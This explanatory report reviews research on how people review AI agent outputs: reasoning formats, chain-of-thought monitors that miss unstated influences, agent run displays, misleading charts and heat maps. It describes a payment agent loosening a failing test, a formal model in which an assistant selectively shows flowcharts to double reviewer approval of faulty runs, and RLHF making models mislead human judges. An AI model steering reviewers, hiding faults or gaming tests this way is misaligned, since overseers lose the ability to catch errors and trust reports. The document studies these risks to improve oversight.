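In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), readers' preferences were also a poor guide to which formats helped them find errors. Fifty people compared six formats, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller questions. All six versions of each problem reached the same correct answer, but some of the reasoning contained a single planted error. People preferred the plans and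 the smaller questions, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in the plain steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they often reported high trust but little willingness to check.

The traces that Lim and colleagues used averaged only about four steps. A plan adds little to a text that short, but it might help a reader find the right part of a trace that runs to many pages. Neither experiment tested whether it does. Together, the two experiments give good reason not to choose a format by asking reviewers which one they like.

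### Influences the model never writes down

If something influences a model's decision but never appears in its written reasoning, even a careful reader can't catch it from that reasoning alone.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such influences by changing one detail of a case at a time. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether to approve loan applications. The researchers made two versions of each application, with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. They counted how often the model approved only the first version and how often it approved only the second. If religion had no influence, the two counts should be about equal.

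Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, the model rejected the first applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio. It approved the second, who had the same ratio, on the grounds that good creditworthiness outweighed it. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one application would have no reason to suspect that religion had played a part.

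A model can use information from its input without putting it into words, just as people can be swayed by a detail they don't notice, so an influence missing from the written reasoning doesn't imply that the model is hiding anything. But Arcuschin and colleagues found many cases in which a model did cite the detail that had affected its decision.

Deliberate concealment may be easier to detect than influence a model was never told to hide. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) either mentioned an irrelevant detail to a model in passing or told the model to act on the detail and conceal having done so. An AI monitor then searched the reasoning for signs of the influence. In three of the four kinds of task, it missed more influences when the detail had only been mentioned in passing, even though it had been told which detail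 to look for. The instruction to conceal tended to appear in the trace, but the passing remark often did not. For some models the monitor had only summaries, so part of what it missed may have been in the raw traces. Tests in which researchers tell a model to hide something may therefore make traces look more revealing than they are in ordinary use.

The payment agent's trace likewise can't rule out reward hacking. Its remark about rounding may be the whole reason the agent loosened the test, but training can influence an edit without that influence appearing in the trace. Training can also change which reasons a model includes in its written reasoning. The reviewer can reject the edit without knowing why the agent made it. To find out whether pressure to pass tests played a part, someone would have to run the agent many times on similar tasks, with and without a failing test, and compare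 its edits.

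## Reviewing a run as steps, flowchart or checklist

Many agents show their work as a list of steps, with a little reasoning beside each action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three experiments on how people check such lists, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses websites, runs code and handles files.

### Errors in the list of steps

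Magentic-UI proposes a plan that the user can edit, then describes each action as it works. It also takes regular screenshots, and clicking an action opens the matching screenshot. The user can collapse a group of actions into a short summary. The run ends with a "Final Answer".

In the first experiment, participants ran three tasks at once, because people often do something else while an agent works.

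| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart | 9 | 1 | The steps listed three added items, but the cart had gained only two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated the price for a child |

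These results reflect the agent and the person together, since participants could correct the agent or try again. In the aquarium task, even the three people who noticed the estimated price did not reach the right answer. Prices varied by day, and one wanted to use the average, another the maximum and the third the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other by looking at the right moment.

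The person with the wrong pizza order had read the list of steps and believed it. The agent writes the step descriptions itself, so they can be false, like any self-report. Other people noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the 12 people complained that the material was too long, too repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps.

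### Three shorter displays

For the second experiment, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished run. In each, clicking on an item opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted. For the aquarium task, simplified versions might look like this:

| Display | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Flowchart | Find ticket prices → find pass prices → multiply ticket prices by four visits → subtract → answer |
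| Text with citations | "Annual passes cost less than four visits. The agent compared *ticket prices* with *pass prices*." The phrases in italics open screenshots. |
| Checklist | **Requirements:** adult ticket price (found), pass prices (found), ticket price for a five-year-old (not found). **Assumptions:** the family lives outside Washington State and will bring no guests. |

A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right. Someone can usually list the requirements before the run starts, which saves the reviewer from having to remember them. An assumption is a choice the agent made during the run that affects the answer.

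Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first experiment, judged three answers with each display. Two of the three were wrong. Participants could call an answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
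| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Reviewers did best with the checklist, but each display showed different tasks, so the wrong answers in the checklist may have been easier to spot. The gap between the checklist and the flowchart is also only six judgements, which could be chance.

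The scoring was also uneven. The researchers counted "too little information" as a correct judgement for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. This favoured citations, so it can't explain why the checklist did better than citations.

None of the displays made review quick. Before each task, participants estimated how long they would need to do it themselves, and their estimates averaged between seven and eight minutes. Reviewing the agent's answer took about as long, although that time included thinking aloud and writing down reasons.

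### A reasonable process taken as proof

Six of the 12 participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another said they would have followed a similar process. This may be why people caught the fewest wrong answers with the flowchart, which showed little except the process.

Like the "update tests" box in the payment run, a box labeled "look for tuna appetizers" doesn't show how well the agent carried out the step. The answer can be wrong even when the plan is sensible.

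How much a reasonable process should reassure a reviewer depends on how often wrong answers come from one too. Suppose an agent gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the process looks reasonable for 95 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. These figures are invented. The chance that an answer is right, given a reasonable-looking process, is then

P(right | reasonable) = 95 / (95 + 80) = 54%

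This is barely better than the 50% the reviewer started with. But 20 of the 25 answers (80%) with an odd-looking process are wrong. An odd step is therefore a good reason to investigate, while a list of sensible steps is only a weak reason to accept the answer.

Some participants did use the agent's process to find errors. One task asked for hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant rejected the agent's answer because the agent had not checked whether the reviewers had children. Someone who knows what the steps should be can spot a missing step like this in a flowchart.

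Supporting evidence could also falsely reassure reviewers. Four participants said they accepted a wrong answer partly because the display offered evidence for it. When several screenshots supported one claim, some participants didn't look at all of them.

### What the checklist lacked

The checklist was hard to follow because it separated the requirements from the order in which the agent had worked. One participant said the "context is very torn apart", and another didn't know how to use the separate items to reach a decision. Participants opened the full list of steps to work out what had happened eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

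That extra reading probably helps explain why the checklist took longest. It may also explain some of the checklist's success, if confused reviewers went back to the details, where the errors were. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying whether the lack of context makes people think harder.

The list of assumptions helped in a different way, by showing where the agent could have made other choices. One participant said citations keep the reviewer on the agent's path, even when other sources might give another answer. In the payment run, a useful assumption to list would be "A refund may differ from the original fee by one cent." The shop could reject that without reading any code.

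In the experiment, the researchers wrote the checklists by hand and ticked off each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. A system that wrote checklists automatically could make further mistakes, such as leaving out the most important assumption.

Participants liked the checklist best on average, though opinions varied widely. They liked the full Magentic-UI display least, but the eight participants who were also asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first because of its detail.

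### Joining the checklist to the steps

The third experiment tested a display that combined the checklist with the full list of steps. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted.

Twelve new participants each reviewed four runs in the standard display and four in the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of runs with displays, so the comparison was fairer than in the second experiment. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per run.

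The study reports its effects as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so g is −41/62, or −0.65 after the correction. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

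| Measure | Standard display | New display | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct verdicts on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new display probably saved time, but the interval for that effect includes zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes it.

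The slight rise in correct verdicts with the new display came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published figures imply that people rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. They also rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the new one.

The new display also made confidence less informative:

| Verdict | Confidence, standard display | Confidence, new display |
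|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the standard display, people were less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, so a team could have asked a second person to check any answer a reviewer approved with low confidence. This would have helped little with the new display, because people were about equally confident in right and wrong answers. The second row rests on only 11 verdicts per display, though, and the people and tasks behind them may differ.

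The green ticks may have caused some of this false confidence. One participant said a tick makes the system seem completely sure. People also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, and often missed an error in another part of the run. For instance, nine of the 12 participants checked calculations.

Omissions remained hard to find. In one run, the agent had to name the members of Apple's board who had not held top executive posts when they joined. It named only one of the three. A reviewer could confirm that this person fitted the description without learning about the other two. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

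Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may be more useful than asking how confident they are. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 16 people each fixed one silent defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. But people used the scale differently, so a rating is most informative when compared with the same person's other ratings.

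The third experiment may understate how much a better display can help. Many participants repeated the agent's task in their own browser, which could have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### Live pages as evidence

An automatic system can also pick out the evidence for a reviewer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) first examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The average run had 12.3 steps, but a reviewer needed only 3.1 of them to check the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

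They then built a tool that uses a language model to select the web pages that support an agent's answer and opens them live, with the agent's filters and search terms in place. Reviewers can then see errors that a step description leaves out. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest apartment in Detroit had searched in nearby Highland Park. The step description "Search for apartments" sounds correct, but the live page shows the wrong location. The tool found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, so a reviewer who relied on it alone would sometimes lack a page they needed.

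Fourteen people tested the tool against a display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both included the list of steps. Participants had to submit the right answer themselves, so noticing an error was not enough.

| Measure | Source links | Live pages |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the participant was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answer submitted after the agent's was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
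| Right answer submitted overall | 75% | 82% |
| Rated help in identifying problems (1–5) | 2.57 | 4.00 |

The time saving was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. The combined checklist also made people faster without clearly making them more accurate. Both experiments were small enough to miss a moderate improvement in accuracy. Even so, the ratings suggest that people can greatly overestimate how well a display helps them find errors.

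### How developers read a run

In their own work, several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also trusted a reasonable-looking plan to show what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and the result and did not care what happened in between. Another compared the agent's actions with its stated reasons and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said". That check can show that the agent acted consistently with its stated reasons, but those reasons may still be wrong.

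A third developer asked the agent to diagram large code changes, to check whether all the main parts were there and properly connected. This may help reviewers understand the structure of unfamiliar code. But the diagram is drawn by the agent under review, and the connected parts may not work even if the connections look correct.

In the coding sessions studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code later when an agent had strayed further from its plan, so departing from the plan is not necessarily a fault. The researchers advise against using the plan as a checklist, and suggest instead showing the reviewer which planned steps have a match in the log and which actions were never in the plan.

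The four engineers observed by Catalan and colleagues also paid most attention to the plan. Three read it closely. Once the agent started work, two looked around the room until it produced a result or asked a question. At the end, they judged the work mainly by whether the spreadsheet looked right. Only one asked for changes, after noticing inconsistencies in the output.

Catalan and colleagues propose that agents present their plans and reasoning as flowcharts or mind maps to keep people engaged. The Magentic-UI experiments give reason for caution, because the flowchart had the lowest catch rate of the three summaries. A flowchart might hold readers' attention better than a long block of text but still direct it to the plan, which people already read.

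In the interviews, the observations and the Magentic-UI experiments, people relied heavily on the plan and the final result, and much less on how the agent carried out each step. This matters because the recipe and aquarium errors arose while the agent was carrying out a sensible plan. Nearly all the participants were technology workers, so other reviewers may behave differently.

People may also fail to act on a problem they can see. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening to the same extent once a problematic action was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that their judgement was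 needed.

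## Reading charts and visual explanations

Many reviewers see a picture of a run's results instead of a flowchart of its steps. An agent that runs an experiment often plots the results itself, and how it plots them affects what a reviewer can see, even when every number is correct. Reviewers of image-recognition models may also see a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that affected the model's answer.

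### One difference on two axes

Suppose an agent reports that the new version of a program completes 94% of test tasks, compared with 91% for the old version. It could draw the result on either of these axes:

```
Axis from 90 to 95
old  ####                   91%
new  ################       94%

Axis from 0 to 100
old  ##################     91%
new  ###################    94%
```

On the first axis, the new version's bar is four times as long as the old one's. On the second, it is about 3% longer. Edward Tufte, who writes about statistical graphics, proposed a measure of such exaggeration:

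lie factor = (percentage change in the drawing) / (percentage change in the data)

The first chart shows a 3.3% increase as a 300% increase, so its lie factor is about 91. The second has a lie factor of 1, so it doesn't exaggerate the increase, but its two bars nearly fill the axis, which makes it hard to see that failures fell by a third, from 9% to 6%. If failures have serious consequences, a chart of failure rates that starts at zero would be more useful.

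Neither chart shows whether the three-point improvement could be due to chance. If each version attempted 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −4 to 10 percentage points. Each version would have to attempt about 600 tasks for the interval to exclude zero.

### Averages, smoothing and comparisons

A single success rate can also hide a fault that no choice of axis would reveal. The same 91% and 94% could come from these invented results:

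| Task | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a fee | 73 of 80 (91%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| Refund a fee | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All tasks | 91 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

The new version is better overall but much worse at refunds. A chart of the bottom row shows only the improvement.

Smoothing replaces each point on a line with an average of nearby points. If a program succeeds 95% of the time every day except one, when it succeeds only 25% of the time, a seven-day average never drops below 85%. A sudden breakdown then looks like a mild dip that lasts a week. But smoothing makes slow trends easier to see, so it often makes sense to draw both the original and smoothed lines. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which Claude 3.7 plotted Dutch companies' monthly turnover as thin lines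 and the 12-month averages as thick ones.

Readers also judge a result by what appears next to it. In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) showed people a chart of one company's share price or one country's COVID-19 infections. A caption called the company one of the best investments, or the country's pandemic policy one of the most effective, though each ranked somewhat below the middle of its group. The 487 participants included in the analysis estimated that rank on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding grey lines for other companies or countries reduced their average error by 3.25 points for shares and 5.3 for infections.

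Comparison lines that represented the whole range of the data made estimates more accurate, but lines for similar companies or countries, selected by a language model, did not reliably help. For infection data, people did worse with these similar peers than with no comparison, probably because a country's neighbours can be unusual as a group. Yet when participants chose the most useful chart, they picked similar peers about as often as lines that marked percentiles. An agent could cause the same error by plotting its method beside a few related ones and leaving out the strongest competitor.

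Comparison lines also raised trust in the charts by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Nadib and colleagues count this as a benefit, but the captions were just as misleading as before.

### How far distorted charts mislead people

An early experiment, *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015), tested four distorted charts. In *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (2024), Rho, Rau and colleagues compared 14 kinds of distortion. They analysed answers from 68 students, who each saw 56 distorted charts and 56 ordinary charts of the same data. They told the students to work quickly, as people do on social media.

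The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a correct answer with the ordinary chart divided by the odds with the distorted one. The last column expresses each ratio as a share of readers, assuming that 90% read the ordinary chart correctly.

| Distortion | Odds ratio | Readers who would answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart with uneven time intervals | 15.4 | 37% |
| Line chart with an upside-down vertical axis | 7.1 | 56% |
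| Line chart with two different vertical axes | 6.3 | 59% |
| Pie chart with a 3D effect | 4.2 | 68% |
| Scatter plot with a logarithmic axis | 2.9 | 76% |
| Bar chart with an axis that starts above zero | 1.4 | 86% |

Shortening the axis, the best-known trick, did little damage in the study by Rho and colleagues, but they asked questions that readers could answer from the axis labels, not questions about how large a difference looked. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019) found that shortened axes made differences look larger even to people who reported the numbers accurately. A reviewer who can quote both success rates may therefore still overestimate the improvement.

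Warnings help only a little. In an experiment with 441 people, participants rated the difference between two bars from 0 (very small) to 100 (very big). Shortened axes raised their ratings by an average of 32 points. After participants had seen corrections or warnings, shortened axes on new charts still raised ratings by 28 points, both immediately and a week later. The experiment had no untreated group, so even this small drop may have occurred because the new charts were less misleading. Participants also gave lower ratings to accurate charts afterwards, which suggests that some of the change was general caution. Showing the same data on a full axis was the most effective correction at the time, and is easy for a reviewer who has the data.

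### Charts made by AI

Suleymanli and colleagues gave eight AI models 25 questions about Dutch official statistics and scored the resulting charts on 22 yes-or-no criteria. Without guidance, the models rarely followed good chart-design practice. Design advice improved their results, and they did very well when they could also run their code, inspect the chart and revise it. Today's models probably need less help.

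Finding the right data was harder. The search tool that supplied data to the models ranked the intended table first for only 36% of the questions, although most of its other choices held similar data. A reader can't tell from a clear, well-labelled chart that it comes from the wrong table.

According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), research agents that check their own charts mostly look at whether the image is readable and plausible. They rarely recompute the plotted values from the data or check for misleading axes. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes AI-written papers whose text reported findings that their own figures did not show.

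A number in a chart may appear in the agent's files and still be in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searches the files for the value would accept almost all of them, so a reviewer has to trace each important bar to the run it supposedly represents. A number that the reviewer cannot trace may still be correct, since most of the claims that an automatic checker could not certify did have a source.

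AI models can also produce misleading charts on request. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) found that such charts made people less accurate even though the underlying data were correct. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) found that advanced models were often misled too, so asking another AI to read the image is not a dependable safeguard. A program that compares the plotted values with the original data should be more reliable.

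### Heat maps and planted faults

To make a simple heat map, software calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the model's score for its answer:

heat at pixel i = | ∂(score for the answer) / ∂(pixel i) |

In a gradient saliency map, a pixel is brighter if a small change to it would affect the model's output more. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, produces a cleaner map by averaging the maps from several copies of the image with random noise added. If a model estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray and the brightest area is the hospital's label, the model may have learned a shortcut.

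Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heat maps reveal when a model relies on a spurious cue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a cue in one category of training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then added the cue to new images. They counted a model as faulty if the cue switched its answer to the category paired with it in training more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

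The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted cue. A score of 1 means the two were identical. These are the SmoothGrad results for images with a tag:

| Images | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

In the knee and dog images, the heat maps highlighted the tag about as much when the model did not rely on it as when it did. A bright patch over a tag could therefore be a false alarm. When the planted cue was a blurred background, none of the heat-map methods reliably revealed it.

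Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had learned beforehand that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives median ratings:

| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
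|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a model's answer depends on a feature that someone has named in advance, such as stripes. Only people who had both these scores and a warning tended to reject the faulty model. The heat map helped somewhat, since people who saw it gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound one. But that rating was still in the middle of the scale, and a warning did not lower it further.

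These experiments used image classifiers much simpler than current AI systems, and researchers disagreed about the conclusion at the time. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanations might reveal unknown cues. Two newer user studies do not settle the disagreement, because neither asked people to find a fault. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave them enough information and made them trust the model. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people tried to name the object that a map highlighted.

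### Visible breaks and missing evidence

Some recent methods compare heat maps from many images instead of relying on a person to interpret one. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes software that groups similar heat maps and picks out unusual groups. This technique exposed a model that recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. A watermark might seem like an oddity in one map, but it stands out as a pattern across a group. A person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a fault or a legitimate difference.

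Another approach is to measure the effect of a suspected cue directly. *SpurLens* (2025) compares how well a model recognises an object in images with and without the cue. Across 20 combinations of object and cue, its automatic measurements had a correlation of 0.988 with those based on human labels.

A heat map can only highlight what is in the image. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to identify sheep by a coloured patch that the researchers had added to the training images, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Heat maps of those misidentified images could not show the patch, so the researchers traced the mistake back to the training images and made heat maps of those, where the patch was clearly visible.

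Charts have the same strengths and limits. In the payment case, the shop refunds a cent more than the fee it charged on an order of three $1.17 items, and a cent less on an order of three $1.13 items, where it charges $0.34 and refunds $0.33. Suppose a chart shows each order as a dot whose height is the refund minus the fee. Most dots lie on the zero line, but one of these two is a cent above it and the other a cent below, so even someone who can't read the code would see that something is wrong.

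If the agent plotted the average difference instead, the two errors would cancel and the chart would show zero. The chart would also show no error if the agent plotted only single-item orders, because rounding the item and rounding the total then give the same fee.

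## Whether an assistant could steer the verdict through its choice of format

An agent that plots an average in which two errors cancel may have hidden them by accident. *Steering* is any choice of presentation that moves a reviewer's verdict without changing the work, whether or not anyone intends it. The worry that AI assistants could steer their reviewers combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

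- A format can shift verdicts on the same work.
- Training can favour formats that win approval.
- A model can choose a format in order to win approval.

The evidence is strongest that format affects reviewers' verdicts and weakest that a model chooses its format to win approval. A model could use a popular format merely out of habit from training. To show that it is seeking approval, an experiment has to show that it would choose differently if the reviewer had different preferences.

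### Formats that raise approval

Several experiments already described found such shifts. Shoppers bought more after reading an overly positive summary, and people accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw a one-sided argument. Length can have the same effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of a model's explanations. Long explanations made people more confident in the answers than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the extra text changed people's threshold but not their sensitivity.

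In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. When the model explained a wrong answer, participants got the question right 17.2% of the time, less often than when it gave a wrong answer without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

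Layout seems to matter too. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. People tended to prefer answers with bold text and lists. The preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160 for the others. These votes can't show that length or layout caused the preference, because a longer answer may be more useful.

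The researchers could test AI judges more directly, with pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%, counting each tie as half. Layout may therefore affect the verdict of a team's AI reviewer.

### How selective display can double approval

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how far someone can influence a decision just by choosing what evidence to provide. In its example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report the result honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The best investigation for the prosecutor leads to convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed it.

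The same reasoning applies to an assistant that chooses how to display its work. Suppose 40 of every 100 runs are sound, and the reviewer approves a run if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The assistant's goal is to get every run approved. It can show a diff, which in this example reveals any fault, or a flowchart, which always looks clean, as it did for the payment run.

If the assistant always shows the diff, the reviewer approves the 40 sound runs. If it always shows the flowchart, the reviewer learns nothing and rejects everything, because a 40% chance of soundness is too low. But the assistant can also mix the two. Suppose it shows the flowchart for every sound run and for a share x of the faulty ones, and the diff for the rest. Then

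P(sound | flowchart) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6x)

The reviewer approves flowcharts as long as this is at least 0.5:

0.4 ≥ 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6x), so x ≤ 2/3

When x is two thirds, the reviewer sees flowcharts for 40 sound runs and 40 faulty ones and approves all 80. The reviewer sees diffs for the other 20 faulty runs and rejects them.

| What the assistant shows | Runs approved (of 100) | Faulty runs approved | Correct verdicts |
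|---|---|---|---|
| Always the diff | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Always the flowchart | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Flowchart for all sound runs and two thirds of faulty ones | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Approval doubles from 40% to 80%, even though every flowchart and diff is accurate and the reviewer knows the assistant's rule. The reviewer has good reason to approve the flowcharts, because half of them come from sound runs, which is just enough to meet the reviewer's standard.

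No other rule could do better. At least half of the approved runs must be sound, and there are only 40 sound runs, so the reviewer can approve at most 80. More generally, if a share p of runs is sound and the reviewer requires a higher probability t,

maximum approval = p / t

A stricter reviewer is much harder to steer. One who required a 90% chance that a run was sound would approve at most 44 of every 100 runs (0.4 / 0.9), including about 4 faulty ones instead of 40.

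Under the assistant's best rule, the original reviewer reaches the correct verdict on 60 runs, the same number as if they rejected every run without looking. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a similar model, in which an AI knows the truth about several items and a person has to guess it. If the items are unrelated, the person does no better with the AI's preferred display than with none. If they are related, the display can raise the expected number of correct guesses, but never by more than half. In an example with six related items, the gain was 26%.

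### What the persuasion model assumes

The calculation's main assumption is that the assistant knows which runs are faulty. Suppose it recognises only half of the 60 faulty runs. The other 30 would look sound to it, as would the 40 sound runs. If it honestly reported everything it knew, the reviewer would approve those 70 runs, because 57% of them are sound. Steering could add only 10 more before the share of sound runs fell below half. The reviewer would still approve 80 runs in total, but 10 of those approvals would be due to steering instead of 40. If the payment agent thought a one-cent tolerance was normal, it didn't know of any fault to hide.

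The assistant must also be able to commit to its rule. After any particular faulty run, it would do better to show the flowchart than the diff. But if it always did this, all 100 runs would appear as flowcharts, and a reviewer who expected this would approve none of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that laws, contracts or a reputation can hold people to a rule. They also prove that a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so 80% is an upper limit for the assistant, and the actual figure may be lower.

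Training might give an AI a similar commitment, since a finished model keeps the same habits across many runs. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human approval turns a model's text into a persuasive signal of the kind Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. The comparison is plausible, but training might not produce the best possible rule, or even one that treats faulty runs differently from sound ones.

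The ceiling also holds only if the reviewer knows the rule and allows for it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models both sophisticated readers, who take account of how an algorithm selected the information, and naive ones, who don't. A naive reviewer who took every clean flowchart at face value would approve all 100 runs if the assistant never showed a diff, while a reviewer who always opened the diff would approve only the 40 sound runs.

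### Training on human preferences

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people's judgements depend partly on layout, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to the layouts that people rate highly, and the main model can learn to use those layouts.

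Zhang and colleagues tested both steps. They started with preference data from which they had removed examples containing bold text or lists, and then added a few in which the preferred answer differed only in layout:

| Added examples | Feature | Reward model's preference for the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of the data | Bold text | 57.5% | 88.0% |
| 0.7% of the data | Lists | 51.0% | 77.5% |

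A preference of 50% would mean the feature made no difference. When the researchers used such reward models to train Llama 3 8B, it used bold text and lists more often. This also happened with the reward model that had seen no added examples, so removing the obvious cases from the data was not enough to prevent it. The experiment is good evidence that training can favour a format, but bold text and lists don't necessarily hide faults.

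### Convincing answers that are still wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes faulty work harder to catch. People judged the work of models before and after they were trained this way, on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 people judging had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could write and run their own tests.

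For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest available tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
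| Questions, specific evaluations | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. But people's catch rate fell from 59% to 35% for wrong answers with the specific evaluations, and from 70% to 52% for faulty programs. They put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

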